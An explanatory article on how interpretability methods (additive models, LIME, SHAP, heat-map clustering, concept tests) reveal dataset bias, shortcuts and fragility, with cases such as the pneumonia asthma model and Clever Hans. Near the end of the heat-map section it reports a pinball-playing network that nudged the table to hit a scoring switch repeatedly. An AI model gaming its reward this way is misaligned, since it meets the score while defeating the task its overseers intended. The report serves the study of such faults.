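# How transparency helps detect dataset biases, fragility and spurious correlations in machine learning models

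## What is transparency claimed to reveal?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose settings, or parameters, a computer fits to examples. For example, given thousands of chest X-rays that doctors have labelled as healthy or diseased, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs mostly match the labels. The finished model can then label new X-rays. Some models are small enough to read, such as a list of five rules or a points score a bank might use for loans. Others, especially deep neural networks, have millions of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model labelled a given X-ray "diseased". Such models are called opaque, or "black boxes".

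Research on transparency, also called interpretability or explainable AI (XAI), aims to show people how a model arrives at its outputs. A common argument for this research is that it exposes hidden faults. A model can score well in testing and still rely on a quirk of its data, fail when a few pixels change, or treat two groups of people differently for no good reason. Someone who can see what the model relies on may catch these faults before they do harm.

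### Three claims, two readings

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) break this argument into three claims. Interpretability helps people detect and then correct bias in the training data. It makes models more robust by highlighting small input changes that could alter the prediction. It can also help ensure that only meaningful variables drive the output.

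The survey makes a stronger claim about meaningful variables than about bias or robustness. It says that interpretability "helps" with bias and "facilitates" robustness, but for meaningful variables it describes interpretability as "guaranteeing that an underlying truthful causality exists in the model reasoning". The weaker claims can be read to mean that people who can see a model's workings find some faults they would otherwise miss, while the stronger one suggests that a model is sound if its workings look sound.

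A single well-documented case can support the modest claim that transparency sometimes reveals faults in a model. One pneumonia model, for example, rated asthmatic patients as lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The stronger claim, that transparency reliably reveals faults, requires an explanation that matches what the model computes, including on inputs nobody has examined, and a reader who can recognise a fault on sight. Even then, a variable that looks sensible may only be correlated with what matters.

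Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not hold to the strong reading. A few pages later they write that a machine learning model "only discovers correlations among the data it learns from", and they suggest that an explainable model might give a first intuition about causes or help check the results of proper causal methods. Their table of research goals lists seven works under causality and more than a hundred under informativeness. Yet in the same list of goals they again use the language of guarantee, this time for fairness.

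Later writing also shifts between a strong claim and a modest one. Baker and Xiang (2023) state in the abstract of *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* that explainability can "ensure" fairness and robustness, but in the introduction they say only that it supports the assessment of both. By contrast, Pi (2023) argues in *Beyond XAI* that many explanations fail to reflect the model's actual logic, that people can manipulate them to hide a bias, and that explainability is not enough on its own. These objections seriously weaken the strong claim but not the modest one, since a tool that sometimes misleads can still reveal real faults.

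### Transparent models

A transparent model is one whose workings a person can follow without a second tool to interpret it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort such models into three grades, taken from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time, as with a decision tree of four or five questions. It is *decomposable* if a person can state what every input, parameter and calculation means. A house-price model that adds up one curve for floor area, one for the age of the building and so on is decomposable even with sixty curves, which are too many for anyone to hold in mind at once.

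The remaining grade, *algorithmic transparency*, has the least settled definition. Lipton applies it to the training algorithm. Mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution for a linear model, but not for a deep network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps the three grades but uses this one for models whose calculations from input to output can be inspected. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues combine the two senses. The choice between them probably matters little for finding faults. A proof that training has one solution does not show whether that solution relies on the wrong feature, and being able to inspect a calculation does not help if it is too long to follow.

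Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also treat the grades as nested, so any simulatable model is also decomposable. Lipton instead sees trade-offs. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs so heavily engineered that nobody can say what they mean. He does not consider any family of models inherently transparent, since an unwieldy rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model's readable parts can also mislead. In his example, a linear model may associate flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

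### Post hoc explanations

The usual way to explain an opaque model is post hoc, using a separate method after training. This leaves the model unchanged, so it loses no accuracy, but the explanation can misdescribe how the model behaves.

Many of these methods also explain only one prediction at a time. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that most methods then available would, at best, produce explanations that are reliable locally but misleading globally. Lipton makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

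Most searches for faults use one or more of four kinds of explanation. *Feature attribution* gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction; for an image, the scores form a heat map. The Shapley value, a popular scoring rule from game theory, treats the features as players and the prediction as the outcome of their game. A widely used tool called SHAP is built on it. The calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how each one changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over every possible order of revealing the features.

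Suppose a loan model approves 50% of applicants on average. Knowing only one applicant's income raises their chance of approval to 70%, knowing only their postcode raises it to 60%, and knowing both raises it to 75%. Income adds 20 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added second, so its score is the average, 17.5. Postcode adds 10 or 5, so its score is 7.5. The scores add up to the full 25-point increase. They describe the model and don't measure whether postcodes are related to who repays a loan.

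*Concept tests* explain a model's output in terms of properties that people can name, such as stripes, whereas attribution usually explains it in terms of pixels. Researchers collect pictures with and without stripes, find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets (the concept activation vector), and measure how sensitive an output such as "zebra" is to movement along that direction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list concept activation vectors among the standard tools for describing a model's general behaviour.

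*Counterfactual examples* show the smallest change to an input that would flip the model's output, such as another £3,000 of income for a rejected borrower. Comparing the altered input with the original shows which features the model was using. *Training-data attribution* scores each training example by how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained without it. A simpler method, which Lipton describes, lists the training examples closest to the present case in the model's internal representation.

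### The faults in question

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the cases or outcomes the model has to handle. If a city uses reports from a phone app to predict where potholes will form, it will have little data for streets where few people own smartphones, and the model's predictions will direct repair crews elsewhere.

A spurious correlation is an association in the data that does not reflect the relation the model should learn and may not hold when the model is used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time in front of water. They can also come from how the data was sampled. If only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature, the signature predicts "waterbird"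 in that dataset but not elsewhere.

Such a correlation becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy would be the distraction. So an explanation can show that a model uses the background, but someone who knows the model's purpose has to judge whether that is a fault.

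Fragility is a model's tendency to fail when its input changes slightly or when conditions differ from training. A voice assistant that works in a quiet office but fails next to an extractor fan is fragile. So is an image classifier that mislabels an image after an adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to alter the output, which may be too slight for a person to see.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and the number of swimmers, so the two rise together although neither causes the other. In the bird example, Steinmann and colleagues identify the confounder as the bird's characteristics, which determine both where it lives and which label it gets. Some machine learning papers use the word for the shortcut feature itself, here the water. Steinmann and colleagues rightly advise against this, because it makes the problem's cause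 hard to tell from its symptom.

When a model makes decisions about people, a protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the decision should not improperly depend on. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a first name does about sex.

Several of these terms can apply to the same fault. A shortage of photographs of cows on beaches is a dataset bias, the resulting link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on that link has learned a shortcut and is fragile when shown cows on beaches.

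### Clever Hans and the test score

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) took the name from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before crowds in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in the horse's abilities, and in 1904 an official commission found no trickery.

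The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions, as he reports in *Clever Hans*. When he showed the horse numbered cards, 98% of the answers were right if the questioner knew the number, and 8% if nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

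Hans passed test after test because each one contained the cue. Test accuracy in machine learning has the same weakness. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This detects models that have only memorised their training examples, but two random parts of one dataset share the same correlations, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

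Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images with every star at the top right or bottom left and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when they changed the positions it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the original data: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Measuring accuracy on images with the same layout cannot distinguish between these rules.

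In a hypothetical test set of 500 cows and 500 camels, 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the camels are on sand. A model that classifies by the ground alone gets 950 of the 1,000 right, but it gets all 25 cows on sand wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. Computing that number requires labels for the ground in each picture, which people normally add only if they already suspect the ground is a problem. Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available in practice.

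They add that the problem also arises during development. Engineers choose between candidate models by their accuracy on a validation set, which comes from the same data, so the choice can favour a model that uses the shortcut. Cases that would expose the shortcut are often too rare to make the selection reliable.

Lipton argues that common metrics use only predictions and correct labels, and that people ask for an interpretation when these leave out something they care about. This is a reason to want more than a test score, but it does not show that the extra information has to come from inside the model.

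### The rival: behavioural audits

Pfungst tested the horse with what would now count as a behavioural audit, which compares outputs across groups or altered inputs without examining the system's inner workings. An auditor of a hiring model can change the name on a CV and see whether the score moves. Steinmann and colleagues describe a version for music software, the "method of irrelevant transformations", in which a tester makes small changes that should not affect the answer, such as cropping a recording or adjusting its tone, and checks whether performance drops.

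Audits can be run on a model whose owner will not reveal its parameters, and they measure the model's behaviour directly, so they don't depend on an explanation being faithful. However, they test only what the auditor thinks to vary. Steinmann and colleagues find that such methods generally need domain expertise to pick the right alterations, which makes them highly dependent on the task.

A badly designed audit can also be falsely reassuring. Pfungst's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. The horse got 72% of those right, against 24% of the 25 trials in which it certainly had not. When the two groups are combined, as von Osten combined them, Hans seems to have been right about half the time without seeing anyone, which looks like proof that the horse needed no visual signal. The larger blinders showed that the cue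 was visual but could not show what it was, and Pfungst found the head movement by watching von Osten.

An explanation adds something if it reveals a cue that nobody had thought to vary, such as a hospital's metal tag on an X-ray, or if it makes a known kind of fault easier to find. It adds much less if a simple comparison of groups would have caught the same problem. Lipton asks that papers on post hoc methods state a clear objective and show that the explanation achieves it. For fault-finding, a fair test would give two teams the same model, data and time, provide explanations to only one team, and count the faults each team finds.

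## How does a readable model show faults in its training data?

The most direct way to see what a model relies on is to train one that people can read. For tabular data, such as patients' ages and test results, a common choice is the generalized additive model (GAM), which fits one curve to each column and adds the curves together. A quirk in the training data can then appear as an odd shape in a curve, which someone who knows the subject may notice.

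### One curve per column

The model has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

Suppose y records whether a pneumonia patient died. Then E[y] is the predicted probability of death, each x is one column of the table, and each f is a curve that converts the value in that column into points. The baseline b is the same for everyone. The link function g converts the probability to a scale where adding points makes sense. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is usually the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of about −2.2.

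*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model for pneumonia. Each of its curves averages zero over the training patients, so points above zero mean more risk than average. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the other curves add nothing, an 86-year-old with that fever goes from the starting score of −2.2 to at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, a risk of about 30%. Anyone can plot the curves the model uses to make its predictions, with the column's value along the bottom and the points up the side.

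Statisticians traditionally fit the curves with splines, which are smooth lines made of joined pieces. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds them from decision trees instead. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. Training starts from the baseline and grows a small tree that uses only one column, say age, to predict the remaining errors. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the age curve, then fits a tree on the next column to the remaining error, and keeps cycling through the columns. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01, which means adding a hundredth of each tree's output. The steps are so small that the order of the columns doesn't matter.

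The age trees add up to a step-shaped curve that works as a lookup table, giving the points for a patient's age. The computer repeats the procedure on random resamples of the patients and averages the results. The spread between repetitions determines the error bars on each curve.

A sum of separate curves cannot capture an effect that depends on two columns at once. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest. EBMs can therefore include a few pairwise terms, each readable as a heat map. Caruana and colleagues fitted the single curves first, then ranked all 1,035 pairs of columns by how well each accounted for the remaining error, and kept 10.

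### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The pneumonia model grew out of a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler additive model that uses only straight lines. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

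Another method in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. This made no medical sense, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. People with asthma also tend to seek care as soon as they notice symptoms, according to the North Carolina Medical Journal's introduction to an interview with Caruana.

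An invented example shows why ordinary testing misses this fault. Suppose untreated pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 15% of those with it. The hospital puts everyone with asthma in intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 5%, and leaves the others untreated. In log-odds, a 5% risk is −2.94 and a 10% risk is −2.20, so the fitted model lowers the log-odds of death by about 0.75 for patients with asthma. The developers test the model on 1,000 new asthma patients from the same hospital. It predicts 50 deaths, and about 50 patients die.

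The model passes the test because the new patients also went to intensive care. If the hospital uses the model to choose whom to send home, patients with asthma will look safest, and 150 of every 1,000 of them will die. For that decision, the step should have been about +0.46, the difference in log-odds between 10% and 15%. The dataset is biased for this purpose because it records who died after the hospital's usual care, but the decision depends on who would die without it.

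The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on real patients. They could have dealt with asthma, for example by retraining the networks without that column, but they were worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might have recommended sending them home.

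Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, but report no test of this. A behavioural audit could have tested it by changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes", but the readable rule is what first drew attention to asthma.

For their 2015 model, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, with 46 columns for each. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and estimated that the odds of death were 20% lower for asthma, 18% lower for chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive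 care also explained the two newer findings, but had not confirmed it.

### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues looked for the same distortion in measurements such as blood tests. Untreated risk should rise smoothly as a patient's kidneys fail, but doctors often start treatment when a test result reaches a memorable number. If they follow that threshold strictly and the treatment works, the risk curve drops suddenly there, because patients just above it do better than patients just below. If they follow it loosely, the drop is spread out, so risk peaks at middling values and falls again among the sickest patients. Both shapes appeared when Lengerich and colleagues simulated such treatment rules.

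They then examined three decades of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, known as the MIMIC datasets. Too much sodium in the blood is dangerous, and the risk of death rises once sodium passes 145 milliequivalents per litre. But the risk starts to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest data, risk also rises and then falls with creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. It is highest between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre.

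The treatment records fit this account. Patients receive more water and electrolytes at the sodium level where the curve turns down, and the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. These treatment changes are better evidence than an odd curve alone, although Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that proving cause and effect would require prospective studies.

The researchers also automated the search. One test checks whether a sudden step fits the recorded deaths better than a sloping line in the same place. Another finds points where a curve stops rising and starts to fall. It excludes valleys, because these usually mark the healthy range of a measurement. Some jumps have faded over the years, including those at ages 50, 55 and 60, but the one at 80 remains.

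A jump can also come from the fitting method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found dips in an EBM's risk curve at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, and attributed them to treatment thresholds. In a later experiment, they kept the patients' measurements but generated new outcomes from smooth curves, so that no real jumps existed. Tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. This weakens the treatment explanation, since at least some of the real curve's shapes can appear without any treatment effect. Before attributing a jump to a treatment threshold, an analyst needs evidence such as the treatment records that Lengerich and colleagues used.

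### Missing values and thin data

Some odd shapes in a model's curves come from the way people recorded the data. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero because the database stored every normal heart rate as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125 beats per minute. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, plotted the EBM curve for heart rate and found that it was flat across this gap, where it added 0.22 to the risk. At zero it subtracted 0.04. The model had filled the gap by connecting the high risks on either side. It would therefore add 0.22 to the risk of a new patient with a recorded pulse of 80, even though that rate is normal.

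Filling gaps with the average distorts the risk curve in a different way. Chen and colleagues studied the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood, in an intensive-care dataset. A healthy ratio is around 1,000. Doctors had not measured it in 60% of the patients, mostly those who seemed to be breathing well. Whoever prepared the data had given these patients the average of the measured values, about 323. The risk curve drops sharply at exactly that value.

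The model's overall accuracy barely drops, since most patients recorded at 323 are at low risk. But a patient whose measured ratio is 323 has poor lung function and gets a falsely reassuring prediction. Redrawing the curve can't fix this, because both kinds of patient have the same recorded ratio.

Chen and colleagues wrote a detector that finds the step containing the column's average and checks whether the curve bends unusually sharply there. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous columns, including one whose spike they had not noticed by eye. Two more sophisticated ways of filling gaps, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements or from similar patients, did not solve the problem. They gave healthy patients ratios well below 1,000, which lowered the predicted risk of sick patients at ratios from 0 to 800, whereas filling gaps with the average had distorted it mainly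 at one value.

Curves can also be wrong where there are few cases. In one pneumonia model, the risk of death seems to fall after age 100, but very few patients were over 95, and the error bars there are wide enough to fit a flat line. Caruana and colleagues, who built the model, think mild overfitting is the likely cause, though they note that people who live that long may be unusually robust. They were also unsure about a smaller jump in risk at 86, which may be an artefact or may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Readers need the error bars and the number of patients at each value to judge such shapes.

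### Same accuracy, different curves

Even a curve without such problems is only one of several that might fit the data. Suppose a table lists each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, and being heavy should add 0.6 points. A model can give all 0.6 to one column, 0.3 to each, or 1.2 to kilograms and −0.6 to pounds. All three make the same predictions, but in the last one a high weight in pounds seems to protect people.

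Real columns are rarely exact copies, but many overlap enough to cause the same trouble. EBMs tend to spread credit among overlapping columns because they are trained on each column in turn. But *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran and Das Mahapatra, 2023) reports that EBMs can show spurious interactions with redundant columns, and that one column can dominate all the pairwise terms.

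Missing columns matter too. The pneumonia data have no column for how aggressively doctors treated each patient. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), adding one and retraining the model would probably make asthma appear to raise the risk, as doctors would expect.

Chang and colleagues found a more troubling disagreement among several GAMs trained to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The models' AUCs were all between 0.742 and 0.745. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while an EBM variant that always chose the most informative column next showed almost none and was slightly more accurate. The EBM variant's curve for race could look harmless because other columns that overlap with race accounted for the effect. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer models that spread credit across many columns when the aim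 is to find bias, though they say there is no easy way to tell which curve is closer to the true causes.

The statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same murder. He suggested averaging many good models, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that many different averages may fit equally well. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) displays 3 of 92 GAMs as examples and describes the choice of which one to show users as largely unexplored.

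A practical response is to compare several models before trusting a curve. The asthma pattern passes this check because the rule learner, logistic regression and GAMs all found it, but the curve for race does not. In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), a study of childhood asthma in coastal Virginia, a simpler regression made sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, look protective. The effect disappeared in a model with pairwise terms, possibly because sulphur dioxide interacts with temperature and with nitrogen dioxide. The odd result may therefore have come from the simpler model's assumptions rather than from errors in the records.

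### What the reader has to supply

Someone also has to recognise that a curve is odd, so a fault that looks medically plausible could pass unnoticed. Any doctor would question the asthma result. The heart-rate curve was harder to explain because it resulted from how hospitals stored normal readings, and Chen and colleagues note that earlier users of the data had missed the problem.

Reading every curve also becomes impractical as the number of columns grows. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data had 3,956 columns and the model had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined only the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients. This can explain a particular prediction, but a fault that affects few people may be in a curve that nobody examines.

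### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as those on bail or medical treatment should rest on transparent models, because post hoc explanations of opaque ones are unreliable. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. An explanation can even match the model's predictions while using different features. For example, because age and criminal record correlate with race, an explanation that cites race could closely match a model that never uses it.

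Rudin also argues that transparent models need not be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. The rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

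In her own work on New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements, partly by exposing errors in the dataset.

The evidence on accuracy supports Rudin on average but not in every case. Across ten datasets, Chang and colleagues found that EBMs had an average AUC of 0.866. Of the opaque methods, boosted trees that could combine several columns had the same average, and random forests had 0.855. But on one of the intensive-care datasets, random forests reached 0.860 and EBMs 0.834. A neural network also outperformed the readable models in the Virginia study. Rudin accepts that some field may need an opaque model, though she had not come across such a field.

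*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) offers a reason why such gaps are often small. Noisy data tend to allow many models of similar accuracy, and when there are many, a simple one is more likely to be among them. But having many good models also limits what Rudin's argument can establish, because transparency shows only what a particular model computes, and an equally accurate model might reveal a fault in the data that this one does not. The GAMs that disagreed about race were all transparent, and each curve accurately described its own model.

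Rudin's case is weakest for raw images and text. A photograph can be stored as a table with one column per pixel, but a curve for the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a reader, since the same pixel may show fur in one picture and sky in the next. She replies that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) supports this with examples of neural networks that classify images by comparing them with known cases and match the accuracy of unconstrained networks. These networks have to be designed that way from the start, so they don't help someone check an ordinary image classifier already in use.

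## How do explanations expose shortcuts in an opaque model?

Developers can check an opaque model that is already in use by computing explanations of its predictions and looking for features that should not matter, such as a watermark. Because a post hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, finding such a feature does not prove that the model relies on it. Developers can test whether it does by removing the feature from some inputs, or adding it to others, and seeing whether the output changes.

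### Approximating the model around one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used method. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. If greying out the animal barely changes the output but greying out the snow lowers it sharply, the formula gives the snow a large weight. For text, LIME deletes words instead.

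Formally, the explanation for an input x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. When g is a weighted sum,

L(f, g, πx) = Σ πx(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches z keeps. The weight πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, so g has to match f most closely on copies that resemble x. The penalty limits g to a fixed number of patches or words, such as ten, so a person can read the result.

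To see whether people notice a shortcut in such explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

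Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the second look may explain some of the change. The shortcut was also fairly easy to spot, since nearly half the students suspected snow from the photographs and predictions alone.

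Ribeiro and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier on the standard 20 Newsgroups dataset to tell forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

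To test the classifier outside the forum, they collected 819 web pages about each subject. Its accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then removed many of the suspect words from the training data by hand and trained a second classifier. Its accuracy was lower on the forum posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%, so a developer who compared the two only on forum posts would have chosen the one that generalized worse.

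LIME can miss shortcuts that are not tied to particular patches of an image. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", greying out any one patch reveals little, because the tint is everywhere. LIME's weighted sum can also match the model poorly if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input, although LIME can measure and report the mismatch. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on transparent models that used at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words the explanations should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average.

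Reading thousands of such explanations is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a procedure that picks a few examples for a person to review. It scores each word by its importance in explanations across the dataset, then repeatedly adds the example whose explanation covers the most important words not yet shown. This favours common patterns, so a shortcut that affects few cases may never appear. The procedure also depends on the same word recurring in different documents, so it does not transfer directly to photographs, where a patch of one image has no exact counterpart in another.

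### Sorting the heat maps of a whole dataset

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues developed for images, compares entire heat maps instead. It computes one for every image of interest, groups similar maps and shows the groups to a person.

The heat maps come from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

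Ri = Σj (zij / Σi zij) · Rj

Rj is the relevance that unit j has received, and zij is how much unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. When the calculation reaches the pixels, the pixels' scores add up to the original output.

SpRAy next shrinks the maps to the same small size and builds a graph that links each map to the maps it resembles. If W is the matrix of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of each map's total link strength, the graph Laplacian is D − W. Four groups with no links between them would give the Laplacian exactly four eigenvalues of zero. Real groups have weak links between them, so analysts look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups. The matching eigenvectors give each map a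 few coordinates that place similar maps close together, and a standard clustering algorithm then sorts the maps into groups.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied these tools to PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They compared a deep neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise local patterns in an image. Both recognised horses well. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one.

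Two tests confirmed that the older classifier used the tag as a shortcut. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell markedly, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

People found the horse tag by looking at individual heat maps. SpRAy then detected it without prior information about it, by sorting the classifier's horse maps into four groups. One group showed a horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps by position. A cue whose position varied from picture to picture might therefore be harder to detect.

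Better evidence for the automated search came from the deep network, which had seemed sound. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane pictures in which the network relied on the borders. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the edges, mostly with plain blue around aeroplanes. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed the problem. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

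A person still has to decide which groups are faults. Sometimes the warning sign is a missing feature. In a network trained to play a pinball video game, the heat maps stopped highlighting the flippers. Recorded games showed that this was because the network was nudging the table to send the ball over a high-scoring switch repeatedly, for which a real pinball machine would have ended its turn for tilting.

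### Testing for a named concept

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a classifier labels a person in a photograph as a doctor and the heat map highlights the face, the classifier may be responding to sex, age or a surgical mask. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses a similar example to introduce concept activation vectors, which let an analyst test directly whether a concept such as "woman" affected the prediction.

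*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method. To find the vector, the analyst records the activity in one layer of the network as a list of numbers for each picture, then trains a linear classifier to tell pictures of the concept from random ones. The vector v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the pictures of the concept.

The analyst then takes pictures of one class, say doctors, and calculates for each how the score for "doctor" would change if the layer's activity moved slightly along v:

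S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, h is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into the class score, and ∇h is the gradient of h. The concept's overall score is the share of pictures for which S(x) is positive. If a small step towards "woman" lowers the doctor score in 160 of 200 pictures and raises it in the other 40, the overall score is 0.2. Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even a meaningless one, so the analyst repeats the calculation with different random pictures and checks that the result consistently differs from the scores of meaningless directions.

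A shortcut shows up as a strong score for a concept that should be irrelevant, such as "hospital tag" for the class "pneumonia". The analyst can choose concepts after training, and the training data doesn't need labels for them. But the analyst has to suspect the tag before collecting pictures of it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* named automatic concept discovery as future work, and sparse autoencoders are one later attempt at it.

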